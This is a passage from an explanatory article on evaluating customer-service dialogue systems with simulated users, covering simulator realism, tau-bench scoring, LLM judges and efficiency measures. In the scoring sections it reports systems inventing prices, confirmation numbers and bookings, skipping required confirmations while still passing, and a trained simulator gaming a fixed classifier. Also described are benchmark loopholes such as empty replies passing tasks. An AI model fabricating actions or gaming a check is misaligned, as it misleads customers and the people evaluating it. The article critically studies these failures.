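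One of the study's paired conversations shows a milder form of this. A customer, Daiki Johnson, wants to return an air purifier. The participant and GPT-4o both open with the item and the complaint. When the system asks for a name, zip code and order number, the participant types only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later, when asked to identify the order, says "I am not sure". GPT-4o gives the name and zip code in a full sentence and adds, before being asked again, that it doesn't remember the order number. Its closing message confirms the item, the order and the refund method. GPT-4o finishes in three turns and the participant in eight, partly because the system fails to find the participant's account from the same name and zip code that worked for GPT-4o.

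Zhou and colleagues measure front-loading as the share of the customer's words that fall in the first two messages. On a subset of 50 tasks, this share was 32% for people and 43% for GPT-5 mini. The share automatically rises when a conversation is short, so a simulated user that needs fewer turns for any reason will appear to front-load more.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, avoid this problem by splitting each user's task into separate pieces of information and recording when each one comes up. In real conversations with chatbots, users revealed 56% of the task in their first message. Two current models prompted to act as the user, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, revealed between 70% and 77%. Models newer than GPT-4 therefore still have this fault, but people also reveal much of the task at the start, so a simulated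 user that opened every conversation with "Hi, I need help" would be unrealistic too.

### Word counts and role-players

Most of the behavioural scores in the likeness index come from matching words and patterns, which is transparent but crude. For example, the word "instead" counts as a change of approach wherever it occurs. The score for reactions to errors covers all of the customer's messages, not just those that follow an error, so it measures how often customers sound annoyed or change course in general. Zhou and colleagues checked one conclusion with a separate model trained to recognise formal writing, which classed 70% of a simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

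The Dice formula also makes the index sensitive to rare behaviour, because a handful of messages can change the score of a whole component. On the 50-task subset, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5 mini never did, so it scored 0. If it had asked in 1.0% of its messages, it would have scored 89. The index also mostly compares averages, so a model that played the same average customer 165 times could score well on many of its measures without reproducing the range of people a business serves.

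The human data also has a weakness, because the participants were reading from a card and had no broken air purifier and no money at stake. Some real customers would be angrier or more persistent, and would know their own order better. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% spoke English as their main language.

How much people say at a time also depends on whether they speak or type. In the data that Sekulić and colleagues used, real callers to a car-servicing line averaged 3.4 words per utterance, while crowd workers playing tourists in MultiWOZ's typed dialogues averaged 13.1. A simulator that matched one group perfectly would therefore imitate the other poorly.

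### Real support chats

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, used more than 97,000 support chats between a telecommunications company's human staff and customers with real problems. In one chat, a customer's TV decoder will not turn on. The customer front-loads information by explaining this in the first message and adding that all the cables are in order. Most later replies are short, such as just a phone number or the French for "ok, thanks". When asked to choose a pickup point for the new decoder, the customer pastes the wrong address, writes "heu pardon" ("er, sorry") and pastes another.

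GPT-4o mini read each chat and wrote descriptions of the customer and the support agent. For the main test, it then played both roles from those descriptions. To test how realistic these conversations were, the researchers trained a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into two groups, on an equal mix of real and simulated conversations. If the classifier is right no more than 50% of the time on conversations it has not seen, it can't tell real from simulated. With GPT-4o mini, it was right every time, even after another model had translated all the conversations into polite English, so slang and spelling mistakes weren't the only differences.

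The classifier was also always right when a different model played the customer and GPT-4o mini played only the support agent, which suggests that the agent's messages alone were enough to identify a conversation as simulated. In a fairer test of the simulated customer, GPT-4o mini wrote single customer messages at points in real chats. The classifier still recognised these messages with 92.9% accuracy.

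Sixteen volunteers from the researchers' company also compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real, and cast 333 votes. The researchers converted the votes to Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. Real conversations scored 1,111 for realism and GPT-4o mini's scored 845, the lowest of the five sources. The number of votes is small, but when the researchers resampled them at random 1,000 times, GPT-4o mini came last essentially every time.

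As a judge, GPT-4o mini gave the customer in its own conversations 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and the real customers 4.52, whereas the volunteers rated the real customers slightly more coherent. Language models tend to favour text they have written, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini also rated the customers played by several other models above the real ones. The real chats also contained errors from a program that replaced names and addresses with invented ones to protect privacy. In the decoder chat, the agent calls the customer by a name the customer never gave, and a street address appears in the middle of a sentence where it makes no sense, which a judge looking for contradictions would mark down. A developer who relied on GPT-4o mini's coherence score to choose a simulated customer would have ranked the least realistic one first.

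### Rewriting the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model how people behave. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and gave it to GPT-5 mini for 50 of the tasks. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
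|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Outcome calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Likeness index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

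Politeness and front-loading moved closer to the human figures. Uncertainty, which had been about as common as in people, became twice as common as in people. Emotional messages became rarer, despite the instruction to show frustration. The index fell by more than six points, and success rates moved further from those with people. These results come from one prompt tried on one model, and a better prompt may exist.

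Other attempts suggest that prompting has limits. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to spread its request over several short messages and make the occasional typo. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, rated its opening messages 3% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of people searching for information by conversation, found that a default simulator averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. It tested an instruction to be terse, rounds of automatic prompt revision, and examples of real short messages. The summary statistics shifted, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones, and the examples made no difference to its accuracy. Only changing the model's learned weights closed the gap.

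One possible reason is that models exaggerate hand-written directions about how to behave. Zhu and colleagues, cited in *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), call this "directive amplification" and say its extent depends on the model. For example, a person told to sound unsure might hesitate once, while a model might hesitate in every other message.

### Training a model to be the user

Companies train models like GPT-4o to be helpful assistants that give complete, well-organised answers, but a user has the opposite role. Naous and colleagues therefore started with a small open model that had no assistant training, the base version of Llama 3 8B, and trained it on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o briefly summarised what the user wanted in each conversation. The resulting model, UserLM-8B, learned to write the user's next message from that summary and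 the conversation so far, and to write a stop marker where the real user had left.

UserLM-8B was much better than GPT-4o at staying in the role of the user. In one test, the user asks a quiz question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8B. In another test, the assistant suggests doing something else. GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for UserLM-8B. GPT-4o mini, though a weaker assistant than GPT-4o, did better than it on both tests.

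These gains did not carry over to τ-bench. In Zhou and colleagues' study, UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the likeness index, nine points below GPT-4o, and the other three purpose-built models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM-8B averaged 4.8 names, numbers and similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. It sounded certain in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

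Its training helps explain this. The training summaries were deliberately incomplete, so UserLM-8B learned to supply its own details. Naous and colleagues found that in simulated coding and maths conversations, it often added demands that were not in its instructions, such as a name for a function, while GPT-4o almost never did. These additions can make conversations about programming livelier, but in τ-bench, where only one outcome counts as correct, an invented demand can invalidate the test.

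Training works better when the data come from the service in question. Veyret and colleagues trained six small models, none with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on their real support chats. Volunteers gave the best model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a realism rating of 1,103, compared with 1,111 for real conversations, a difference too small to rank them on 333 votes. The classifier still recognised 97.7% of full conversations correctly. The researchers suggest that each simulated chat can look plausible while the collection as a whole differs from the real one, for instance because some kinds of customer are missing. The small models may also have had an unfair advantage over GPT-4o mini, because they were trained on chats with the same garbled names and addresses as the real ones in the test.

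The volunteers judged whether the customers seemed real and coherent, but not whether they pursued the right goal, which a test of the system depends on. Gul and colleagues measured both. They count a simulated conversation as valid if the user conveys at least 80% of the task, ends the conversation properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out the instructions, and passes as human with at least one of three detectors. GPT-5.6-Sol, a current OpenAI model with a prompt, conveyed most of the task but seldom sounded human, and 6.7% of its conversations were valid. UserLM-8B sounded human more often but conveyed less of the task, and 13.0% of its conversations were valid.

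Gul and colleagues first trained their own model, UserLM-2.0, on real users, then rewarded it for covering the task and for fooling a classifier. With a fixed classifier, the model soon learned to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the model's latest output. They also tried using a language model to judge naturalness, but the resulting users were easier to detect than users trained with no reward for naturalness. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for real conversations. Its rate fell to 12.6% on tasks with seven separate pieces of information, which are closer to a demanding customer-service scenario. A detector trained specifically on its output still recognised most of its conversations. The researchers trained and tested the model only on chatbot conversations, with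 no bookings or orders to change.

Phan and colleagues have since made progress on τ-bench itself with MIMESIS, a model with 9 billion parameters. They trained it on human conversations and on users' own reports of why they had written each message and what they thought of the reply. They then rewarded it for showing 13 kinds of behaviour found in those conversations, such as changing the requirements part-way through or failing to answer a clarifying question properly. This second stage used customer-support scenarios with records and policies, and the model was penalised for contradicting the facts of the scenario or announcing the behaviour instead of showing it. MIMESIS scored higher on Zhou and colleagues' likeness index than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the poor results of earlier purpose-built models on τ-bench do not rule out the approach. However, the index measures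 likeness to paid participants playing a part, so a company would need to compare such a model with its own customers before relying on it.

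## How goal completion is scored

Developers need a rule for deciding whether each finished conversation with a simulated user succeeded. They usually match the details the system collected against the user's goal, compare the final database with the correct one, or have a language model such as GPT-4 read the transcript and decide. These methods can give different results for the same conversation.

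### Matching the details of the goal

Many systems built for datasets such as MultiWOZ keep a record, called the dialogue state, of the slots filled so far. If the user asks for a moderately priced hotel with wifi, the state might be "price = moderate, internet = yes". At the end of the conversation, a program compares the dialogue state with the user's goal. The conversation counts as successful if the state holds the right value for every constraint and the system has supplied every requested fact.

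This rule takes little compute, gives the same answer every time, and lets a tester see exactly which slot was wrong. However, it works only if goals are written as slots and values and the system keeps a matching record. Many systems built on recent language models keep no record except the conversation itself.

Kazi and colleagues consider the rule less suitable for simulated users, because the system would lose marks for details it never heard.

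### The database check

In τ-bench, the score for a conversation is the product of two numbers, each of which is either 0 or 1:

reward = correct final database × required information conveyed

The score is the product of two numbers, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the database at the end of the conversation is identical to the correct one, which the scoring program produces by carrying out the task writer's listed solution on a fresh copy of the records. The second is 1 only if the system's messages contain every piece of information on a short list. Failing either check makes the score 0, so there is no partial credit.

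For Mei Davis, the solution is a single action, returning the water bottle. The required information is the two amounts she asked about, 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation could end in several ways:

| What the system does | Database | Information | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both amounts and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but gives only the first amount | 1 | 0 | 0 |
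| Gives both amounts but exchanges the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts and returns the bottle without waiting for her "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows why Yao and colleagues call a reward of 1 necessary for success but perhaps not sufficient. This system skipped the confirmation that the shop's policy requires, but the final records are the same as if it had asked. Scoring only the outcome is useful when two good systems ask their questions in a different order, but it also misses broken rules that leave no trace in the database.

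The information half of the check is cruder because it only searches the system's messages for the listed text. A system that attached each amount to the wrong option would still pass. In this task, the database half would probably catch the mistake, because Mei Davis would then choose the exchanges. When a customer only wants information and nothing in the database should change, the check relies on the text search alone.

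The check also relies on the tools working properly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that τ²-bench's tool for cancelling flights never releases the seats, and that a rule in a telecom tool requiring a phone line to be active before it receives more data had been disabled. A faulty tool changes the correct database and the system's database in the same way, so the two still match and the error does not show up in the score.

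### GPT-4 as the judge

A language model can score any transcript, even without a database or a goal broken into slots. Kazi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short rubric and no examples of scored conversations, and asked it to explain each decision. The rubric counts only the requests the simulated user made. It assigns a 0 if the system failed "to complete any requests", which could mean that the system missed at least one request or that it missed all of them. When a system completed some requests but not others, the score therefore depends on how GPT-4 interpreted the phrase.

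A judge that has only the transcript can't check whether the system completed a task. For example, a message confirming a room booking looks the same whether or not the booking exists.

The Cambridge hotel conversation that Kazi and colleagues print is a good test of the three rules, because the simulated user left out half of its constraints:

| Detail in the goal | Did the user mention it? | What the system did |
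|---|---|---|
| Moderate price | Yes | Offered the Ashley Hotel as moderately priced |
| Free wifi | Yes | Said that the hotel had it |
| Three stars | Yes, while accepting the offer | Replied "Absolutely" and booked |
| Six people | No | Never asked |
| Four nights | No | Never asked |
| Starting on Sunday | No | Never asked |
| Reference number | No | Gave one anyway: 123456 |

Under the matching rule, the conversation fails. The system's record can contain at most three of the six constraints, unless it guessed the others.

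It would also fail a database check, which Kazi and colleagues did not use. To pass, the database would have to contain a booking for six people for four nights from Sunday, and the system could have made that booking only by luck. The reference number looks invented, so there may have been no booking at all.

A judge following the rubric can pass the same conversation because the system appeared to provide everything the user asked for, and the judge cannot check whether the Ashley Hotel really has three stars. If the judge's prompt had included the original goal and an instruction to check every detail, it should have failed the conversation. Describing a method as "scored by GPT-4" is therefore incomplete without the prompt.

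Scoring the system only on what the user requested is too generous here, because nobody can book a hotel room without a date. It also makes the test easier when the simulated user is worse, since a user that forgets half its goal gives the system less to do. A tester who has the goals can apply both the judge's rubric and the matching rule, then read the conversations where the results differ. If the judge passes a conversation that the matching rule fails, the simulated user may have left something out, as it did here, or the system may have claimed to do something it had not done.

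### How often GPT-4 agrees with people

Kazi and colleagues measured the 90% agreement between GPT-4 and people on 50 conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played both the system and the user, using the plain prompt for the user. Four people scored each conversation, and their majority decision was the human score. When they split evenly, they discussed the conversation until they agreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.796, where 0 means that two scorers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means that they always agree. Both figures show good agreement for a judge that costs very little to run.

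However, they are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Kazi and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 score 50 conversations for each of the three user prompts. GPT-4 passed 78% to 88% of them, and people passed 60% to 72%.

| Prompt for the simulated user | Passed by people | Passed by GPT-4 | Fewest possible disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33 of 50 (66%) | 39 of 50 (78%) | 6 |
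| Reasoning | 36 of 50 (72%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 8 |
| Checklist | 30 of 50 (60%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 13 |

The last column follows from the other two. If GPT-4 passed 39 conversations with the plain prompt and people passed 33, they must have disagreed on at least six. They could therefore have agreed on at most 88%, which is below the reported 90%. For the checklist prompt, the maximum is 74%. The two sets of results therefore cannot describe the same judgements, even though Kazi and colleagues present the agreement figures as a closer analysis of this comparison.

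Kazi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.912 and a Matthews correlation of 0.797, which summarise the same counts in other ways. Only one division of the 50 conversations fits all four agreement figures. GPT-4 and people both passed 26, both failed 19, and disagreed on five, with GPT-4 stricter on two of these and more lenient on three, or the reverse. People must therefore have passed 28 or 29 conversations in the agreement test, whereas they passed 33 in the comparison.

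GPT-4's own scores also vary between parts of the paper. In a larger run with the same models in the same roles, it passed 62% of conversations with the plain prompt, 60% with the reasoning prompt and 56% with the checklist. The checklist's fall from 86% to 56% is too large to be due to chance, so the conversations or the scoring instructions may have differed. The human scorers in the earlier comparison saw the user's goal next to each conversation, which may have led them to penalize omissions that GPT-4 ignored, as in the hotel example.

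These differences matter because the judge is supposed to rank systems. In the larger run with the plain prompt, the GPT-4 judge passed 94% of conversations with Llama 3 as the system and 89% with GPT-4 as the system. Llama 3's five-point lead is smaller than any of the gaps between GPT-4 and people in the table above, so it could be due to the judge being more lenient with Llama 3.

The number of conversations scored also varies. Kazi and colleagues report 94 successes in 107 conversations (88%) with GPT-4 as the system and the reasoning prompt for the simulated user. Most of their other runs had about 200 conversations, and they do not explain the shortfall. If the missing conversations broke down and were counted as failures, the success rate would be about 47%.

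### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Sensitivity is the share of successful conversations that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of failed conversations that it fails. The judge's passes are a mixture of real successes and failures it has missed:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

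Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a hypothetical judge passes 80% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.70. The estimated true success rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.68, or about 0.74. In a test of 1,000 conversations, about 735 would be real successes, and the judge would pass about 720 of them. It would also pass about 80 of the 265 failures, for a total of 800. A judge that almost never fails a good conversation can therefore still inflate the success rate by about six points.

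*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists use the correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates, which the developer has to get by having people score some of the conversations. Such a sample often contains few failed conversations. In Kazi and colleagues' agreement test, people marked only 21 or 22 conversations as failed. If GPT-4 also marked 19 of 22 as failed, its specificity was 86%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 97%.

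Dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 magnifies errors in these estimates. In the made-up example, dividing by 0.68 turns a one-point error in the observed rate into an error of about one and a half points. For a weak judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.2, the same one-point error becomes five points. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad conversations equally often, and no correction is possible.

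*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one set of error rates to compare several systems. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the conversations with each of two systems. The judge's specificity is 0.70 for the first system, as before. The second system often reports bookings it has not made, and the judge accepts these reports, so its specificity there is only 0.50. The true success rates are then about 74% and 63%, but a developer who applied the first system's error rates to both would estimate 74% for each.

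Correcting GPT-4's scores with error rates from a different set of conversations can make them less accurate, as Kazi and colleagues' figures show. In the agreement test, GPT-4's sensitivity was 90% or 93% and its specificity 86% or 90%, depending on which way the five disagreements fell. GPT-4 passed 86% of the conversations with the checklist prompt, while people passed 60%. Applying the error rates from the agreement test would raise the 86% to between 91% and 95%, further from the human result.

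### Faulty tasks

Scoring a task by comparing databases avoids the risk of misreading a transcript, but the score can still be wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with a system that did nothing but return empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. A good system looks up the ticket, applies the rule and explains the refusal, but a system that returns empty replies gets the same score.

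GPT-4o succeeded on about 35% of the same airline tasks, a lower rate than that of the system that did nothing. Yet GPT-4o completed bookings and changes that an empty reply could not, so the airline success rate is hard to interpret without a do-nothing score for comparison. Zhu and colleagues also found that a system could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks by printing the entire database, since the required text would be somewhere in it.

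Other defects make good systems fail. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated that, because of errors in the tasks, even a perfect system could score only about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline scenarios and 53 of the 115 shop scenarios gave too little detail. One kind of scenario tells the user to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several on file. Yao and colleagues' repeated trial runs with one model evidently did not find all such ambiguities. Cuadron and colleagues released a repaired version, τ-Bench Verified.

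A cleaned version of the airline tasks on Princeton's *Benchmark* page keeps 26 of the original 50. Some of the excluded tasks had wrong passenger details in the answer. Others required the system to cancel a flight against the policy, or asked for something impossible because the date had passed. In tasks like these, a system fails if it follows the policy and may pass if it doesn't.

Some tasks have more than one reasonable answer. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, read the τ²-bench policies clause by clause before looking at any conversations. The airline forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, its cheapest fare, but lets any customer pay for a better cabin. It does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. One system might offer this and another might refuse, and either could defend its decision from the text, but the database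 check accepts only one of them.

Cao found that ambiguities like this affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its attempts at those seven and 65% of its attempts at the rest, while the gap for two other models was about five points. Without the seven tasks, GPT-5's overall success rate would have been 64.5% instead of 60%, and its lead over the next model would have been 16.2 points instead of 12.5. Cao argues that the tasks cannot simply be harder, because the strongest model lost the most. Seven tasks are too few to settle that, but the failures on one of them are hard to explain except by ambiguity. The policy allows compensation for a delayed flight "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling". All three models apparently took this to mean that the customer had to change or cancel first, but the answer used for scoring was based on the other reading,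 and they failed all 12 attempts.

The shop's policy also has gaps, but they caused no problems. For instance, it doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the shop's tools block any further changes to a modified order, so the outcome is the same for every system. The airline's tools check far less, and its policy includes a warning that they do not verify whether a customer is entitled to cancel.

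In March 2026, Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released τ³-bench with corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from the Amazon researchers behind τ-Bench Verified, and some came from Anthropic. According to Cao, the new version changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven with ambiguous policies. Sierra changed the scenarios and answers but left the policies as they were. Two tasks depend on whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight, and the new answers allow it in one task but not in the other. Adding a sentence to the policy would have settled both tasks, along with any future task that raises the same question.

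An airline score from the original τ-bench therefore cannot be compared with one from τ-Bench Verified, Princeton's 26 tasks or τ³-bench, even if the same model played the user in all of them.

### When the customer is content but a rule was broken

When people played the τ-bench customers, they were about as likely to report in a survey that the task had succeeded when the conversation failed the database check as when it passed. Zhou and colleagues report that participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful. They rated 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they rated at most 67% as successful.

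GPT-5.1 also scored these conversations as a judge, and was slightly stricter about completion than the participants were, by an average of 0.15 on a five-step scale. In Kazi and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 was more lenient than people, so a developer can't assume that a judge will err in a particular direction. A small average difference can also hide many individual disagreements if the judge is too strict with some conversations and too lenient with others.

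When a participant and the database check disagree, either may be right. Suppose the system refunds a ticket that the airline's policy says is non-refundable. The customer is delighted, but the airline has paid money it did not owe, so the check correctly marks the dialogue as a failure. Customers don't know the policy, so they can't reliably judge whether the system followed it.

The database check can pass a conversation that the participant considers unsuccessful, such as when a system correctly refuses a request. Participants could answer that the system had not completed the task because of a policy issue, which it had clearly explained. In 81% of the conversations where they chose this answer, the database check gave a reward of 1. Both judgments are accurate, because the system did its job but the customer did not get what they wanted. Some of the 33% of passed conversations that participants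 considered unsuccessful may be refusals like these, and if so, that figure overstates the real disagreement.

In other cases the participant is right and the check is wrong. For example, a good booking would be marked as a failure if the task's answer listed the wrong passenger details. Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks, including their faulty answers, and acknowledge that these defects may affect the exact scores. Participants can also make mistakes, such as forgetting a condition on their card. Someone would have to read the disputed conversations alongside the policy and the answer to find out how much each cause contributes.

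A conversation can also satisfy the customer and pass the check when it should have failed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among the successes of three models on τ-bench. GPT-5 judged each conversation, with access to the policy, the correct answer and the full record. A conversation still counted as a success only if the system had also followed the policy, described it accurately, reported prices and other data correctly, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

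| System under test | Shop: database check | Shop: all conditions | Airline: database check | Airline: all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of successes broke at least one condition. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the database check but much lower under the stricter rule. Mistral-Large-3 often made up prices, confirmation numbers or flight details, and a customer who believed them would have had no reason to complain.

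Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it on 94% to 95% of them. The judge therefore seldom reported a violation that wasn't there, but this check doesn't show how many violations it missed. The stricter rule also treats every violation alike, so a small misstatement of the policy counts as much as a fabricated price. A company choosing between these systems would probably want to know how many of the violations could have cost a customer money.

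Some successes were accidental. The simulated user occasionally wrote the stop marker too early, in the message that approved a change, so the conversation ended before the system made the change. If the policy forbade that change, the database was correctly left unchanged, and the system received a reward of 1 despite its mistake.

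## How efficiency and satisfaction are scored

Two systems can make the same hotel booking, one after three messages from the customer and the other after nine, and a success rate counts both the same. Efficiency measures record this difference in effort, and satisfaction ratings record or predict what the customer thought of the conversation.

### Turns, time and effort

The most common efficiency measure is the number of turns. Deriu and colleagues define a turn as one or more utterances by one speaker, and an exchange as two consecutive turns by different speakers. Counting only the user's messages gives about half as many turns as counting both sides, so average lengths from two studies are comparable only if the researchers counted turns the same way.

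Elapsed time is the other traditional measure. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, in *DARPA Communicator*, describe a 2001 evaluation in which frequent travellers telephoned eight travel-planning systems. The researchers logged the total time, the time spent on the task, and the time each part of the system took per turn. With a simulated user, only the system's share of the time means much, because a language model doesn't have to look for an order number and its delay depends on the speed of the computers running it.

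Researchers also count repeated questions, which ask for something the user has already said, and repairs such as "No, I want to leave from Torino," which correct a misunderstanding. Both waste the user's time, but a plain turn count does not separate them from useful turns.

Effort is harder to count. Zhou and colleagues asked human participants whether the system had asked too few, too many or about the right number of clarifying questions, and whether answering them took low, medium or high effort. A simulated user's turn count can fail to reflect a person's effort at all. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated user reseats a SIM card with one tool call, while a person may first have to find a paper clip.

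Fewer turns are not always better. In τ-bench, a system that changes an order without waiting for the customer's "yes" breaks a rule, but it saves an exchange and can still pass the database check, so it would look more efficient.

### One booking with two users

The Cambridge hotel booking shows how a turn count depends on the user. Suppose a system asks for one missing detail at a time, offers a hotel once it has them all, and gives the reference number after the user accepts. A simulated user who gives each detail only when asked will take more turns to book than one who gives them all in the first message.

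| What the user says | Message number, front-loading user | Message number, gradual user |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a hotel in Cambridge | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate price | 1 | 2 |
| Three stars | 1 | 3 |
| Free wifi | 1 | 4 |
| Six people | 1 | 5 |
| From Sunday | 1 | 6 |
| Four nights | 1 | 7 |
| Accepts the hotel | 2 | 8 |
| Says goodbye | 3 | 9 |

The system follows the same rule and makes the same booking both times, but the gradual user needs three times as many messages. The difference in time for a person would be much smaller. Suppose the front-loading user types 30 words and the gradual user 15, both at 40 words a minute, and both take five seconds to read each reply before the goodbye. The first conversation would take about 55 seconds and the second about 63.

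A front-loading user can also hide a difference between two systems. If a second system asked for all the missing details in one message, the gradual user would need only four messages: the opening, the details, the acceptance and the goodbye. The front-loading user would need three with either system, so a developer who tested only with that user would conclude that the two systems were equally efficient.

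### Turn limits and patience

Average length also depends on what happens when a conversation stops making progress. Suppose eight out of ten conversations succeed after six user messages each, and the other two get stuck in a loop.

| How the two stuck conversations end | Average user messages |
|---|---|
| The program stops them after 30 messages | 10.8 |
| The program stops them after 15 messages | 7.8 |
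| The user gives up after 8 messages | 6.4 |
| The researcher leaves them out | 6.0 |

The system is equally good in all four rows. In the first two, the average depends on a limit the developer chose, probably to control costs.

A simulated user will usually carry on until it reaches that limit, because repeating itself carries no penalty. Real customers do not always continue. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, looked at what customers did in Chinese e-commerce conversations after the system failed to understand them. About 64% gave more information, 17% switched to manual customer service and 10% quit.

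The simulated user's endless patience therefore affects the success rate as well. If a system finds the right order only after 25 messages, the conversation counts as a success, though many customers would have left long before. A developer can partly avoid both problems by reporting the share of all conversations that succeeded within five, ten and twenty messages. These figures are the same for any limit above twenty, and they show how much of the success rate depends on patience.

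### PARADISE

A more efficient dialogue system can be less successful. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) starts from an earlier comparison of two train-timetable systems. System A confirmed each detail with a separate question, such as "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" System B included the confirmation in its next question, which asked when the caller wanted to leave. System A succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers could not tell whether success or efficiency mattered more.

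PARADISE settles this by working out from users' satisfaction ratings how much each factor counts. Its formula is:

performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

The first term is task success. κ measures how often the details exchanged in the conversations match those in the scenarios, corrected for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. In an invented example, System A gets 79.5% of the details right and would get 7.9% right by chance, so κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or about 0.78. Correcting for chance lets researchers compare systems whose tasks have different numbers of possible answers.

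Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or repairs. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which describes how widely the values spread. If conversations average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, one with 23 utterances gets (23 − 38.6) / 18.9 = −0.83. The weights α and w come from linear regression, which finds the values that best predict the users' ratings.

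Walker and colleagues demonstrated the method on 16 made-up callers who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The regression gave:

performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

The formula omits the number of utterances because that number rose and fell almost exactly with the number of repairs. The table applies the formula to four of the callers. Its last column converts the performance score back to the satisfaction scale by multiplying it by the standard deviation of the ratings, 1.84, and adding their average, 2.75.

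| Caller | κ | Repairs | Performance | Actual rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B, caller 11 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.43 | 6 | 5.4 |
| System A, caller 5 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.83 | 4 | 4.3 |
| System A, caller 1 | 1.00 | 30 | −0.44 | 1 | 1.9 |
| System B, caller 13 | 0.19 | 18 | −0.61 | 1 | 1.6 |

Caller 1 got the right train but needed 30 repairs, and was as dissatisfied as caller 13, whose call ended with most of the details wrong. By success rate alone, the first call would count as a success and the second as a failure.

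### How much of satisfaction PARADISE explained

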